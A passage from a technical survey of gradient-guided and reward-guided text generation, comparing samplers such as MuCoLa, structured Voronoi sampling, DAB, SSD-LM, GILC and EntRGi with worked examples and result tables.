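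The first term is half the estimated drop in energy, and the second penalizes distant moves. A larger step size α weakens the penalty. If the three-token example used the embeddings instead of one-hot vectors, a program at "bad" with α = 2 would stay there 50% of the time, move to "fine" 45% of the time and move to "good" 5% of the time. With α = 10, it would move to "good" 47% of the time. With one-hot vectors, all other tokens are equally far away, so the penalty only makes the program more likely to stay where it is.

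Because each position has its own softmax, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the text's length instead of exponentially. But the program draws each token independently, so it can again turn "not wonderful" into "truly dull". The Metropolis–Hastings test can reject such a pair, but rejections waste time.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that omits the test and needs half as many gradient computations. They prove that its error vanishes as the step size approaches zero if the log-probability is a quadratic function of x. For other distributions, their bound on the error grows exponentially with the gradient's distance from a linear function, and that distance can be very large for neural networks.

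They also give an example in which the gradient is useless. A variable θ can be −1 or +1, and its log-probability is 2ε sin(πθ/2) plus a constant. The slope is zero at both values, whatever ε is, yet +1 is about 55 times as probable as −1 when ε = 1. The gradient is calculated correctly, but the slope at a token depends on how the function behaves between tokens, which the probabilities of real texts don't determine.

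Their text experiment used BERT to fill in blanks, without a classifier. They masked a quarter of the words in 20 sentences, sampled 25 completions of each with 50 steps per sample, and kept the five most likely. Self-BLEU, which is lower when the completions are more varied, was 86.8 with Gibbs sampling, 82.0 with Gibbs with Gradients, and 72.6 with the new proposal and the test. Overlap with the original texts, a rough sign of quality, was slightly lower with the new method than with Gibbs sampling (21.9 versus 23.8). For one sentence about baseball, four of the five completions from Gibbs sampling were "all of which he started", while the five from the new proposal were all different. More variety after 50 steps suggests faster exploration, but it doesn't show that the method sampled texts in the correct proportions.

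Both proposals remain in use. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on them and keeps the acceptance test.

### Spreading each token over a region

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) turned the distribution over tokens into a continuous one, instead of applying the gradient to the discrete tokens. The continuous distribution should give exactly the same token probabilities after rounding.

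One method divides the embedding space into Voronoi cells, one per token, each containing the points closer to that token's embedding than to any other. It spreads each token's probability over its cell. If the embeddings are −2, 0 and +2 in an interval from −3 to 3, the cells run from −3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3. A sampler that spends 59% of its time in the last cell, which belongs to "good", outputs "good" 59% of the time.

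Inside each cell, the density is a Gaussian cut off at the borders, whose centre depends on the gradient at that token. The sampler uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the draft a random push, simulates its motion over the energy surface for several steps, and then applies an acceptance test. The density jumps at the border between cells, so the simulated motion has to change speed or bounce back there. Amini and colleagues prove that the sampler is correct for this continuous distribution.

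The proof assumes that the density in each cell is scaled correctly. A large cell needs a lower density than a small one to hold the same total probability, so the scaling requires the Gaussian volume of every cell. In the example, all three cells are 2 wide, but GPT-2's embeddings have about a thousand dimensions and form irregularly shaped cells. A year later, the same three researchers and their colleagues acknowledged that the implementation had left out the scaling factors. They tried approximating the volumes, but the methods barely worked in more than 100 dimensions.

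### Why COLD and MuCoLa miss their targets

In that later paper, *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) argue that none of the earlier gradient-based samplers for text converges to its intended distribution. The reasons differ by method.

COLD uses an energy function to sample continuous vectors, then rounds them to words. Suppose "water" and "beer" have the same energy and should therefore appear equally often. The sampler lands near each about equally often. But "beer" has close neighbours in the embedding space, such as "booze" and "hooch", and many of the points near "beer" round to one of these instead. "Beer" may then appear several times less often than "water", only because it has more synonyms. This simplifies COLD, which adjusts logits and rounds with the language model's help, but Du and colleagues say these details don't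 affect the argument.

MuCoLa rounds to real tokens after every step, so it computes the gradient only at real tokens, and it never uses the value of the energy. Energy functions that define different distributions over texts can have the same gradients at those tokens. MuCoLa would behave identically for all of them, so it can sample correctly from at most one of the distributions. In the sine function example from Zhang and colleagues, the slope is zero at both values, so MuCoLa would choose each half the time even when one should be 55 times as common.

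Ordinary Langevin dynamics also uses only gradients, but it takes very small steps, and the slopes along a path add up to the energy difference between its ends. MuCoLa jumps from token to token, so it does not measure the slopes in between.

To measure these errors exactly, Du and colleagues used a toy language with two tokens, −1 and +1, and texts of five tokens arranged in a ring. The energy is lower when neighbouring tokens match. Because only 32 texts are possible, the correct probabilities are easy to compute. The two texts in which all tokens match should together make up 33% of samples. The researchers compared each method's long-run distribution with the correct one for step sizes from about 0.1 to 100. A COLD-like sampler was far off. MuCoLa came fairly close in some range of step sizes but did not match the correct distribution at any step size. The researchers suggest that this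 range may explain why MuCoLa outperforms COLD in practice.

Structured Voronoi sampling converged to the correct distribution, and faster than the other methods, because the two cells of this toy language are the same size. A plain Metropolis sampler, which uses no gradient, did about as well as the new gradient-based samplers. The test can therefore reveal errors in a sampler's target distribution but can't show whether a gradient saves time on real text.

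### A proposal whose probability is easy to compute

MuCoLa rounds to a token after every step, so the probability of moving to a given token is an integral over all the points that round to it. This is why MuCoLa can't simply add the acceptance test.

Du and colleagues removed the rounding. Their proposal weights each token according to its distance from the point the gradient step aims for, and samples directly from these weights. Near neighbours no longer reduce a token's weight. Normalizing requires only a sum over the vocabulary at each position, so the program can compute the probabilities of the move and its reverse and apply the acceptance test.

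This is essentially the proposal of Zhang and colleagues applied to GPT-2's embeddings, except that the penalty sums absolute differences, which worked better than squared distances. With squared distances, a few unusually large coordinates dominated the penalty and the acceptance rate was low.

Skipping the test and taking tiny steps instead is impractical. Du and colleagues prove that, for quadratic log-probabilities, the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as exp(c/(2α)), where α is the step size and c is a positive constant, so halving the step size squares this factor.

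They also built a second sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, which changes one position at a time and never proposes the token already there. The first sampler changes many tokens at once when it starts from random text, but once sentences form it proposes at most one change per step, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing. Their best method therefore starts with the first sampler and switches to the second.

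Gibbs with Gradients had an acceptance rate near zero here, compared with 70% in its original text experiment. The rate was low because the method has no distance penalty. Its linear estimate has to predict the effect of substituting any token in the vocabulary, however distant, and Du and colleagues report extremely high errors at that range. With GPT-2, the gradient at a token is therefore a useful guide to the effect of substituting nearby tokens but a very poor one for distant tokens.

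### Does correct sampling produce better text?

The first test on a real language model sampled 20 tokens from GPT-2 without any classifier, starting from random tokens. Both new samplers soon produced texts whose average energy matched that of ordinary GPT-2 output, while the average for MuCoLa's texts stayed too high. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove that the distribution is right, since a mixture of repetitive and garbled texts could have the same average.

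They then compared the methods on texts of 15 tokens. One task was to write restaurant reviews about seven types of food, and the other was to write positive or negative text. A separate classifier measured success. Variety is the share of distinct word pairs in the sentiment texts.

| Method | Right topic | Perplexity | Right sentiment | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 | 55% | 21.3 | 0.60 |
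| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 57% | 24.3 | 0.60 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 66% | 85.7 | 0.42 |
| Structured Voronoi sampling | 92% | 13.9 | 84% | 32.7 | 0.28 |
| New proposal | 96% | 6.8 | 92% | 39.0 | 0.86 |
| New proposal, then Gibbs with Langevin | 99% | 5.2 | 96% | 23.6 | 0.83 |

The combined method had the highest success rate in both tasks, and its perplexity was close to that of unsteered GPT-2. The size of its lead is uncertain because the baselines did unusually badly. On sentiment, FUDGE barely improved on GPT-2 and MuCoLa reached only 66%, whereas Kumar and colleagues had measured 79% for FUDGE and 88% for MuCoLa in their own tests of positive text. The samples were also small, with 140 topic texts and 120 sentiment texts per method. The samplers needed a lot of computation to write 15 tokens, running for 4,000 steps on topics and 10,000 on sentiment, compared with at most eight rounds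 for BOLT.

A third task, which needed no classifier, was to write a sentence with three given words in fixed positions, for example "shown" in fourth place, "could" in seventh and "far" in tenth. All the samplers satisfied this condition automatically. Perplexity was 95.4 for MuCoLa, 77.2 for structured Voronoi sampling and 55.1 for the combined method, close to the 57.4 of the human sentences the words came from. Because the samplers could differ only in fluency, these results are cleaner evidence that the better sampler helped.

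Du and colleagues warn that a faithful sampler does not necessarily produce better text. A biased sampler may approach its own target faster, and its bias may happen to correct a flaw in the energy. The earlier table of invented reviews shows such a flaw: at λ = 30, "The film was wonderful wonderful joy." had a slightly lower energy than "The film was slow but moving." A correct sampler would therefore produce the first about twice as often as the second, although the second is the more sensible review.

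The classifier weight in their topic and sentiment experiments was almost as high, at 25. At that weight, a text that the classifier rates at 0.99 is 11 times as probable as an equally fluent one rated at 0.90. They also chose step sizes by success rate. The samplers' target distribution therefore strongly favoured high scores and was not the one that Bayes' rule gives for positive text.

Success rates don't distinguish a good sampler from a good optimizer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) directly measures the distance between the output distribution and the target distribution for text that must follow a grammar. Its Markov chains, which use no gradients, came much closer to the target within ten steps than ordinary grammar-constrained generation did.

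### Gradient-chosen hints for ordinary generation

Another weakness of substituting tokens in place is that the program has to repair a sentence word by word, while a language model can write a new one. Pynadath and Zhang (2025) combined the two approaches in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*. Zhang had also co-designed the discrete Langevin proposal. The paper's method, DAB, works with two sequences of real tokens, the response and a list of hints called bias tokens.

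1. The language model writes a response.
2. The program copies the latest response into the bias sequence. One backward pass through the classifier then gives a gradient value for every possible token at every position. The program uses these values to draw a new bias token for each position, choosing among the 250 tokens that the language model considers most likely there.
3. The program computes a penalty for every vocabulary token, equal to the squared distance between its embedding and that of the bias token. It rescales the penalties at each position to match the overall size of the language model's logits.
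4. The language model writes the response again from left to right, each time choosing the token with the highest logit after subtracting the weighted penalty. The weight falls towards the end of the text, as in BOLT.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually for 20 rounds, and the program returns the response that the classifier rates highest.

In the film review, the logits are 2.0 for "dull", 1.0 for "fine" and 0.5 for "wonderful". Suppose their embeddings are −2, 0 and +2, and the bias token is "wonderful". The squared distances from the bias token are then 16, 4 and 0. Rescaling these and applying DAB's weight of 1.05 gives penalties of 2.33, 0.58 and 0. Subtracting the penalties from the logits leaves −0.33, 0.42 and 0.50, so the model outputs "wonderful". The bias tokens don't have to form a fluent sentence, because the reader never sees them and the language model can output a word close to the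 bias token if that word fits better.

Pynadath and Zhang derive DAB from a joint distribution over responses and bias tokens, but their program doesn't sample from that distribution. It is in effect an optimizer that uses a sampler's proposal. It takes a single gradient-based step without an acceptance test, always picks the highest total, and keeps the best-scoring result.

For sentiment, they compared DAB with the earlier methods on the prompts from the PPLM paper. The first three columns are average probabilities.

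| Method | Positive, guiding classifier | Positive, separate classifier | Grammatical | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 15.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 34.8 |
| BOLT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 9.9 |
| DAB | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 11.8 |

DAB controlled the output better than BOLT, but its text was slightly less fluent. After "The horse", for instance, it wrote "is also a very good and reliable companion". The separate classifier gave DAB's text lower scores than the guiding classifier did, so part of the gain was specific to the classifier that supplied the gradient. On prompts that can lead to toxic text, 6.8% of outputs were toxic for both DAB and BOLT, but DAB's worst continuations were less toxic, with an average maximum toxicity of 0.21, compared with 0.26 for BOLT and 0.27 for MuCoLa. When the text had to contain a keyword, both DAB and BOLT succeeded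 about 99% of the time, and DAB had lower perplexity (23.4 against 32.0).

DAB processed 23.2 tokens per second and BOLT 9.5. In BOLT, a bias early in the text affects all the later tokens, so the gradient must be backpropagated through the language model's entire generation. DAB needs only the classifier's gradient at the finished response. In one profile, the most time-consuming operation in the backward pass ran 3,098 times for BOLT and 74 times for DAB. These speeds include the tokens of every draft, not just the final one, and Pynadath and Zhang ran DAB for about twice as many rounds, so a finished text took roughly as long as with BOLT.

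The DAB paper attributes the method's better control to larger jumps. BOLT changed fewer tokens with each round, while DAB kept changing many. DAB also used a different score, the classifier's logit for "positive" minus its logit for "negative", instead of the log-probability. The paper reports that this made the gradient more effective for DAB but not for BOLT, and speculates that the log-probability blurs the gradient's direction. For a classifier with two classes, though, the two gradients differ only in size. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the log-probability is 100 times smaller. DAB feeds the gradient into a softmax with a fixed temperature, so a tiny gradient makes its choice of bias tokens almost random. BOLT is less affected because its optimizer rescales the gradient.

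DAB's control also weakened when it could choose bias tokens from many more than the language model's 250 most likely candidates. That fits the near-zero acceptance rate of Gibbs with Gradients on GPT-2, because a wider choice includes more tokens whose effect the gradient misjudges.

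## 2022–2026: Guiding diffusion language models

BOLT and DAB revise a response by making an ordinary language model rewrite it several times. Diffusion language models revise text as part of normal generation. They start from random noise or a row of blanks and improve all positions together over dozens to thousands of steps. A score can therefore influence the text at every step, before the words are final.

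### Scoring an unfinished text

To train such a model, researchers damage real texts by varying amounts, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict the originals. In continuous diffusion, the damage is random noise added to the vectors that represent the tokens. In masked diffusion, blanks replace some of the tokens. To write a new text, the program starts with pure noise or all blanks. At each step, the denoiser predicts the clean text, and the program uses this prediction to make a slightly less damaged version.

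Classifier guidance, a technique from image generation, applies Bayes' rule to every step:

p(next version | current version, class) ∝ p(next version | current version) × p(class | next version)

The second factor is hard to compute because the next version is still damaged, for example "The film was ___". An ordinary classifier isn't trained on text with blanks, and the correct probability of "positive" is an average over all the ways the model might finish the text. If the model gives "dull", "fine" and "wonderful" probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the classifier would rate the finished reviews at 0.05, 0.60 and 0.98, the average is 0.31. This is easy to compute for one blank, but 50 blanks have about 10^235 possible completions.

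Researchers can guide a diffusion language model with a classifier trained on corrupted text, but they must train a new one for each condition. They can also run an ordinary classifier on the denoiser's current prediction of the finished text, although this prediction is often poor in the early steps.

### Diffusion over vectors and over logits

Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on damaged text in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*. Their model represents each word as a vector, and the classifier learns from the same noisy vectors that it will rate later. At each diffusion step, the program takes three gradient steps on the vectors to raise

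λ log p(next version | current version) + log p(class | next version)

Here λ weights the fluency term, not the score. Image methods omit the fluency term, but Li and colleagues found it essential for fluent text. They also cut the diffusion steps from 2,000 to 200 to save time, which still leaves 600 gradient steps per text.

The classifier is trained on noisy vectors, so its inputs during generation resemble its training data, unlike the soft tokens in most earlier methods. Rounding the final vectors to words remained a problem because they often did not clearly match a single word. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the clean vectors directly at every noise level. During generation, they also replaced each predicted vector with the nearest word vector before adding the next round of noise.

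The method can control the structure of a whole sentence. Given a sequence of parts of speech, for example, it wrote "Zizzi is a local coffee shop located on the outskirts of the city". On the tasks that used a classifier, Li and colleagues report almost twice the success rate of earlier methods for frozen models, and results at least as good as fine-tuning. But they trained their models on two narrow datasets, 50,000 restaurant reviews and 98,000 five-sentence stories.

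Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2022), in *SSD-LM*, wanted to use classifiers that already existed. Their model therefore diffuses over vocabulary logits. A clean token has a logit of +5 in its own place and −5 everywhere else. (With 50,000 tokens, softmax gives the right token a probability of only about 0.31, but that is still 22,000 times the probability of any other token.) The model writes blocks of up to 25 tokens from left to right and refines each block as a whole:

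1. The denoiser reads the finished text and the noisy block, and predicts logits for the clean tokens.
2. Softmax turns these logits into soft tokens, which go into the classifier. The program adds λ times the gradient of the classifier's output to the logits.
3. The program picks tokens from the corrected logits, for instance by sampling, and writes them as +5 and −5 again.
4. It adds slightly less noise than before and returns to step 1.

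The classifier must share the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that each soft token mixes the right embeddings. The classifier needs no other changes. Han and colleagues used a sentiment classifier that other researchers had trained on 58 million tweets. They evaluated 50-token texts with a separate classifier trained on Yelp reviews and compared the results with those from earlier papers.

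| Method | Right sentiment, separate classifier | Right sentiment, guiding classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 60.7% | 73.6% | 29.0 |
| FUDGE | 59.1% | – | 8.4 |
| Mix-and-Match | 68.6% | 93.8% | 122.3 |
| MuCoLa, two classifiers | 86.0% | – | 27.8 |
| DExperts | 94.8% | – | 37.1 |
| GeDi | 99.2% | – | 107.3 |
| SSD-LM | 94.1% | 99.0% | 23.1 |

SSD-LM matched DExperts at a lower perplexity, and the two classifiers differed by only five points on its texts. This small gap is good evidence that the gradient changed the sentiment rather than merely exploiting quirks of one classifier. The table doesn't isolate diffusion's effect, because the methods used different classifiers and base models.

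Han and colleagues also trained SSD-LM and Diffusion-LM on the five-sentence stories. SSD-LM's continuations had a perplexity of 22.9 and Diffusion-LM's 36.0, compared with 18.6 for the human originals. SSD-LM had the advantage of starting from BERT's weights, but Diffusion-LM got worse when they tried the same with it. SSD-LM's main weakness was speed, as it took 25 seconds to generate a block of 25 tokens with 1,000 steps.

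TESS 2, a diffusion language model from 2025, replaced the classifier with a reward model. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) says that TESS 2 also passes on the average embedding at each position. The reward model's feedback becomes less reliable as this average gets further from the embedding of any real token.

### Guiding a text made of blanks

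Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion) represent unfinished text with blanks, so they have no noisy vectors to adjust. At each step, the denoiser gives a probability distribution for every blank, and the program fills in a few. Tokens usually stay fixed once they are filled in. An early choice such as "dull" is therefore as permanent as in left-to-right writing, although the program can fill in the easiest positions first.

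The ideal guided step weights each possible next version by its value v:

p_guided(next | current) ∝ p(next | current) × exp(v(next)/β)

The value is roughly the expected score of the finished text. If the score is the log-probability of the positive class, 1/β has the same role as λ in the earlier losses. Normalizing this distribution would require computing the value of every combination of tokens that could fill the blanks.

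Two groups, Nisonoff and colleagues and Schiff and colleagues, published ways around this in 2025. As Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, describe the standard approach, a network learns to predict the final score from a partly blank text. A first-order Taylor expansion then estimates the value of each possible next version:

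v(next) ≈ v(current) + ∇v(current)·(next − current)

Both versions are one-hot vectors here, with the blank as an extra token. Gibbs with Gradients uses the same kind of linear approximation. The right-hand side is a sum over positions, so each blank gets its own softmax. But the approximation spans the full jump from a blank to a word, and linear approximations over long jumps were very inaccurate for GPT-2. Every new score also requires a new value network.

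### GILC: a value estimate without training

Dou and colleagues' own method, Gradient-Informed Logit Correction (GILC), estimates the value with the denoiser and an ordinary reward model. The exact value of a partly blank text z is

v(z) = β log E[exp(r(x)/β)]

where r is the reward and the average runs over the finished texts x that the model could produce from z. GILC replaces this with the plain average E[r(x)], which is numerically more stable. The two agree when β is large. For strong guidance, with a small β, the exact value instead approaches the reward of the best completion. In the film example with log-probabilities as rewards, the plain average is −2.01, while the exact value is −1.18 at β = 1 and −0.22 at β = 0.1.

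Even the plain average would require finishing the text many times, with a full run of the denoiser each time. GILC looks for a simpler distribution p̃ from which it can draw finished texts in one go. The best choice minimizes the KL divergence from the true distribution of completions, which is the same as minimizing

−E[log p̃(x | z)]

If p̃ treats the positions as independent, this becomes a sum of negative log-probabilities, one for each token. The denoiser minimized essentially this loss in training, so its existing predictions already provide the best independent approximation. GILC fills every blank with an independent draw from these predictions, repeats this n times and averages the rewards:

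v(z) ≈ (1/n) Σ r(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

A shortcut is to score the denoiser's soft prediction once instead of scoring samples. Dou and colleagues compared both estimates with the average reward from complete runs of a DNA model. The sampling estimate's error kept falling as they raised n from 5 to 50, while the soft estimate's error levelled off and remained large even near the end of generation. This is another instance of the relaxation gap, which more computation on the mixture cannot close.

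Sampling has its own error because it draws each word independently, even though words depend on one another. If a review could end in "truly wonderful" or "not dull", sampling will also produce "truly dull" and "not wonderful", and the reward model will rate those too. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this error can matter in natural language.

### Skipping the denoiser's Jacobian

Next, GILC needs the gradient of this estimate. It uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 1, so the reward model receives only real tokens. The full gradient for the current text z would be a product of three factors:

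∂r/∂x · ∂x/∂η · ∂η/∂z

η is the logits of the denoiser's clean prediction. The last factor is the denoiser's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of its output logits with respect to its input. Training a denoiser to predict well doesn't guarantee that these derivatives are useful. The input is also a sequence of tokens and blanks, so the derivatives describe tiny changes towards mixtures of them, which the denoiser never receives as input.

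Dou and colleagues measured the Jacobian's condition number on the DNA model at between 10^4 and 10^5. The condition number is the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which a matrix stretches a vector. A small error in a strongly stretched direction can therefore outweigh a useful signal in a weakly stretched one. A large condition number would do little harm to an exact gradient, but GILC's gradient comes from a few noisy samples.

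So GILC drops the last factor and stops at the logits:

g = (1/n) Σ ∂r/∂x⁽ⁱ⁾ · ∂x⁽ⁱ⁾/∂η

The method adds g/β to the logits, applies softmax and fills in blanks from the corrected probabilities on the usual schedule. This also saves a backward pass through the denoiser. Dou and colleagues' proof that the correction is equivalent to the ideal guided step already substitutes g for the gradient with respect to z. That substitution is an approximation, and it brings back the factor p_i, which shrinks the gradient of improbable tokens.

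To see the effect in the film review example, suppose the blank in "The film was ___" is the only one left to fill, the reward is the classifier's probability, and 1/β is 5. The table uses the exact gradient of the average reward, p_i(r_i − average reward), instead of a noisy estimate.

| Token | Denoiser | Reward | Gradient g | After correction | Ideal guided step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.63 | 0.05 | −0.162 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
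| fine | 0.23 | 0.60 | +0.068 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| wonderful | 0.14 | 0.98 | +0.094 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The correction moves the probabilities in the right direction but much less than it should, and it leaves "fine" ahead of "wonderful". A larger multiplier can correct the size of the change, but not its bias toward tokens that were already probable.

The experiments multiplied the gradient by 10,000 for DNA, 1,000 for proteins and 5,000 for molecules. The paper prints these as values of β, but they are presumably values of 1/β, since dividing the gradient by 10,000 would leave the logits almost unchanged. Taken literally, a multiplier of 10,000 would make a DNA sequence e^100 times as probable as an equally natural one with a reward only 0.01 lower. In practice, 1/β is a step size to tune, and we can no longer use it to identify the distribution the program samples from.

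GILC also has a version for rewards without a gradient. It draws 20 samples, normalizes their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and uses the policy gradient.

### GILC's results on DNA, proteins and molecules

None of GILC's benchmarks involves prose. In the first, a DNA model had to generate 200-letter sequences that strongly switch on genes in a line of human liver cells. One network supplied the reward, and a second, trained on different data, predicted how active the generated sequences would be. A third predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as active sequences usually are. The second benchmark was to find amino-acid sequences that are stable and fold into a given shape.

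| Method | Predicted DNA activity | DNA predicted accessible | Proteins stable and well folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.17 | 1.5% | 34.4% |
| Gradient of a scored average prediction | 3.30 | 0.0% | 34.7% |
| Best-of-20 | 3.73 | 35.8% | 54.7% |
| Best of 20 candidates at every step (SVDD) | 4.84 | 51.9% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning by reward gradients (DRAKES) | 5.61 | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GILC, policy gradient | 5.21 | 84.0% | 69.8% |
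| GILC, reward gradient | 7.04 | 95.2% | 82.4% |

(The protein figure for best-of-20 is doubtful, because the paper also reports that only 45.5% of those proteins were stable.)

GILC with the reward gradient came first on all three measures. It needed one call to the denoiser and five to the reward model per step, compared with 20 of each for SVDD. In the second row, the gradient came from scoring the denoiser's average prediction. This raised the predicted activity to 3.30, but none of the sequences passed the accessibility test. The paper labels this row "classifier guidance", but it does not test a value network trained on damaged sequences.

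GILC raised the share of stable proteins from 36.6% to 97.9%, but the share that folded correctly fell from 90.9% to 84.3%.

Restoring the Jacobian weakened the guidance. DNA activity fell from 7.04 to 4.18 and protein success fell from 82.4% to 70.1%, although the share of proteins that folded correctly rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Protein success also fell in the policy-gradient version, from 69.8% to 48.9%, so the loss of control doesn't depend on differentiating the reward model.

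The value estimate is least accurate in the early steps, when most of the text is blank. Making more of the reward calls in those steps, while keeping the total the same, raised DNA activity to 7.04, from 6.20 with an even schedule.

On small molecules, the ranking of GILC's two versions reversed. The task was to hit a requested value for one of six physical properties, and the policy gradient had the lower error on all six. For heat capacity, the average error was 1.53 with the policy gradient and 2.23 with the reward gradient. The paper's text nevertheless calls the reward gradient the best overall. The comparison is uneven because the policy gradient had 20 samples per step and the reward gradient only five, but a reward model's gradient is clearly not always more useful than a few additional reward values.

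### Less noise, the same bias

*VGAS* (Kim, August 2026), a follow-up to GILC, reduces the noise in GILC's gradient. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax computes the softmax derivative for one draw of noise, although many draws would have produced the same winning token. The reward model's gradient depends only on the winning token, so Kim keeps that gradient and averages the softmax derivative over eight noise draws that all produce the same token. This needs no additional calls to either network.

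The averaging can't increase the gradient's variance, but it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the bias remains. The bias arises because the backward pass still uses the slope at one real token to predict the effect of switching to another.

Kim then adds a search over 20 sequences. At each step, the program copies the sequences whose estimated reward has risen most and drops others. Finally, Kim divides the increases by their current spread. The increases shrink during generation, so a fixed rule would select too harshly early on or hardly at all later.

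| Method | Predicted DNA activity | Proteins stable and well folded |
|---|---|---|
| GILC, run by Kim | 6.21 | 67.5% |
| With averaged derivatives | 6.35 | 70.1% |
| With search | 6.84 | 74.5% |
| With search scaled by the spread | 7.33 | 82.1% |

Noise reduction accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the full search is running, the effect of noise reduction cannot be distinguished from the variation between runs. The search also reduces variety, as only 49% of the DNA sequences in the final set were distinct.

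Kim obtained lower scores for GILC than Dou and colleagues did. On DNA, Kim's 6.21 nearly matches the 6.20 that Dou and colleagues measured with evenly spread reward calls, so the schedule may explain the difference. The schedule can't fully explain the difference on proteins, because their even schedule still reached 76.9%. Kim also ran the trained guidance of Nisonoff and colleagues at its default settings. DNA activity rose only from 0.18 to 1.10, no sequences passed the accessibility test, and protein success did not change.

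### Reward gradients in text diffusion

Tejaswi and colleagues did test reward gradients on prose, with Dream and LLaDA as the writers. They correct the logits at every blank, as GILC does, but give the reward model a different input. Their method, EntRGi, mixes the soft token with the embedding of a sampled token:

input = (1 − w) × soft token + w × sampled token

The weight w is the entropy of the denoiser's prediction divided by the maximum possible entropy, which is about 11 here. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The soft token is close to a real token and gives a cleaner gradient where the denoiser is confident, while the sampled token keeps the input more realistic where it is uncertain.

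The input rarely gets close to a real token at uncertain positions. The prediction of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 for the film review has an entropy of 0.91, so w is only 0.08. At entropies of 4 to 6, which Tejaswi and colleagues call moderate to high, w is between 0.36 and 0.55, and roughly half of the input is still a mixture.

Dream generated four responses to each prompt. These results show the reward of the best response and the average reward of all four on RM-Bench, one of the three prompt collections used, at two sampling temperatures.

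| Reward model's input | Best of 4, τ = 0.1 | Average, τ = 0.1 | Best of 4, τ = 0.7 | Average, τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 3.05 | 3.02 | 5.11 | 2.98 |
| Soft token | 3.33 | 2.59 | 5.45 | 3.29 |
| Straight-through | 4.72 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 2.66 |
| EntRGi | 4.90 | 2.75 | 5.70 | 3.41 |

The paper states that all three gradient methods consistently beat best-of-N, but at the low temperature they all lowered the average reward on these prompts. Without guidance, the four responses had nearly equal rewards, so picking the best gained little. Guidance made the responses more varied, and much of its apparent advantage came from choosing among them afterwards. On another collection, Reward-Bench-2, guidance helped directly, with EntRGi raising the average reward from 0.05 to 1.62 at the low temperature.

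The differences were much smaller when a separate language model judged the best responses. On RM-Bench at the higher temperature, EntRGi scored 4.04 and unguided text scored 4.02. Tejaswi and colleagues normally took three gradient steps per diffusion step. Beyond four, the judge's ratings collapsed, although the reward on Reward-Bench-2 kept rising until about the fifth, so the gradient was increasing the reward while making the text worse.

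LLaDA shares only about half its vocabulary with the reward models. Tejaswi and colleagues set the embeddings of the missing tokens to zero, so the gradient carries no information about them. EntRGi still raised the average reward on all three collections, for example from 3.73 to 4.50 on Reward-Bench-2 with one of the reward models.

### Changing the strength during generation

Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, let a program learn how strongly to guide LLaDA at each stage. They use classifier-free guidance, which needs no classifier and no gradient of a score. The denoiser predicts each blank once with the instructions and once without them, and the program exaggerates the difference:

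guided logits = logits without + (1 + γ)(logits with − logits without)

A small controller chooses γ from 13 values between 0 and 3 and keeps each choice for several steps. It learns by trial and error from the quality of the finished text. Zhou and Van de Cruys decided against rewarding it at every step because, they argue, a mostly blank text carries little information about the final score. The same lack of information makes GILC's early value estimates inaccurate.

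They tested the controller on writing sentences with given keywords, changing the sentiment of a text and rewriting sentences to a given length. They report that it balanced control and quality better than any fixed strength. The controller learned a different pattern of strengths for each task, so a schedule tuned for sentiment may be wrong for keywords, even with the same model.

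## 2023–2026: Reward models as the score during decoding

A sentiment classifier can't measure whether a response is helpful, truthful or correct, so researchers who want these qualities steer with reward models. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number for a prompt and response together. It is trained on pairs of responses in which people marked the better one. Lin and Zhang argue that small, task-specific classifiers restrict earlier gradient methods to narrow goals, whereas one reward model can rate a response to almost any prompt. PPLM's classifier had a single layer, while the reward models in this section have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

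Developers first built reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from its original behaviour. For a prompt x and a response y, RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average reward − (1/α) × KL divergence of π from π_ref

where π_ref is the original model and α sets the strength of the reward. The solution is

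π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(α r(x, y))

This has the same form as the Bayes rule for positive reviews, with exp(αr) in place of the classifier's probability. At α = 1, a reward 2 points higher multiplies a response's relative probability by 7.4. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reward-guided decoding as a counterpart of RLHF that doesn't change the model's weights.

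### Searching with a reward model

Every candidate in best-of-N is text that the language model wrote in the ordinary way, so there is no relaxation gap, and the program can generate all N candidates in parallel. If a single response is good with probability σ, the chance of at least one good response among N is

1 − (1 − σ)^N

If each sample has a 1% chance of being good (σ = 1%), 64 samples will include a good response 47% of the time. At σ = 0.1%, that falls to 6%, and it would take about 640 samples to get back to 47%. This is the main argument for using a gradient, which might lead to good responses that the model almost never writes.

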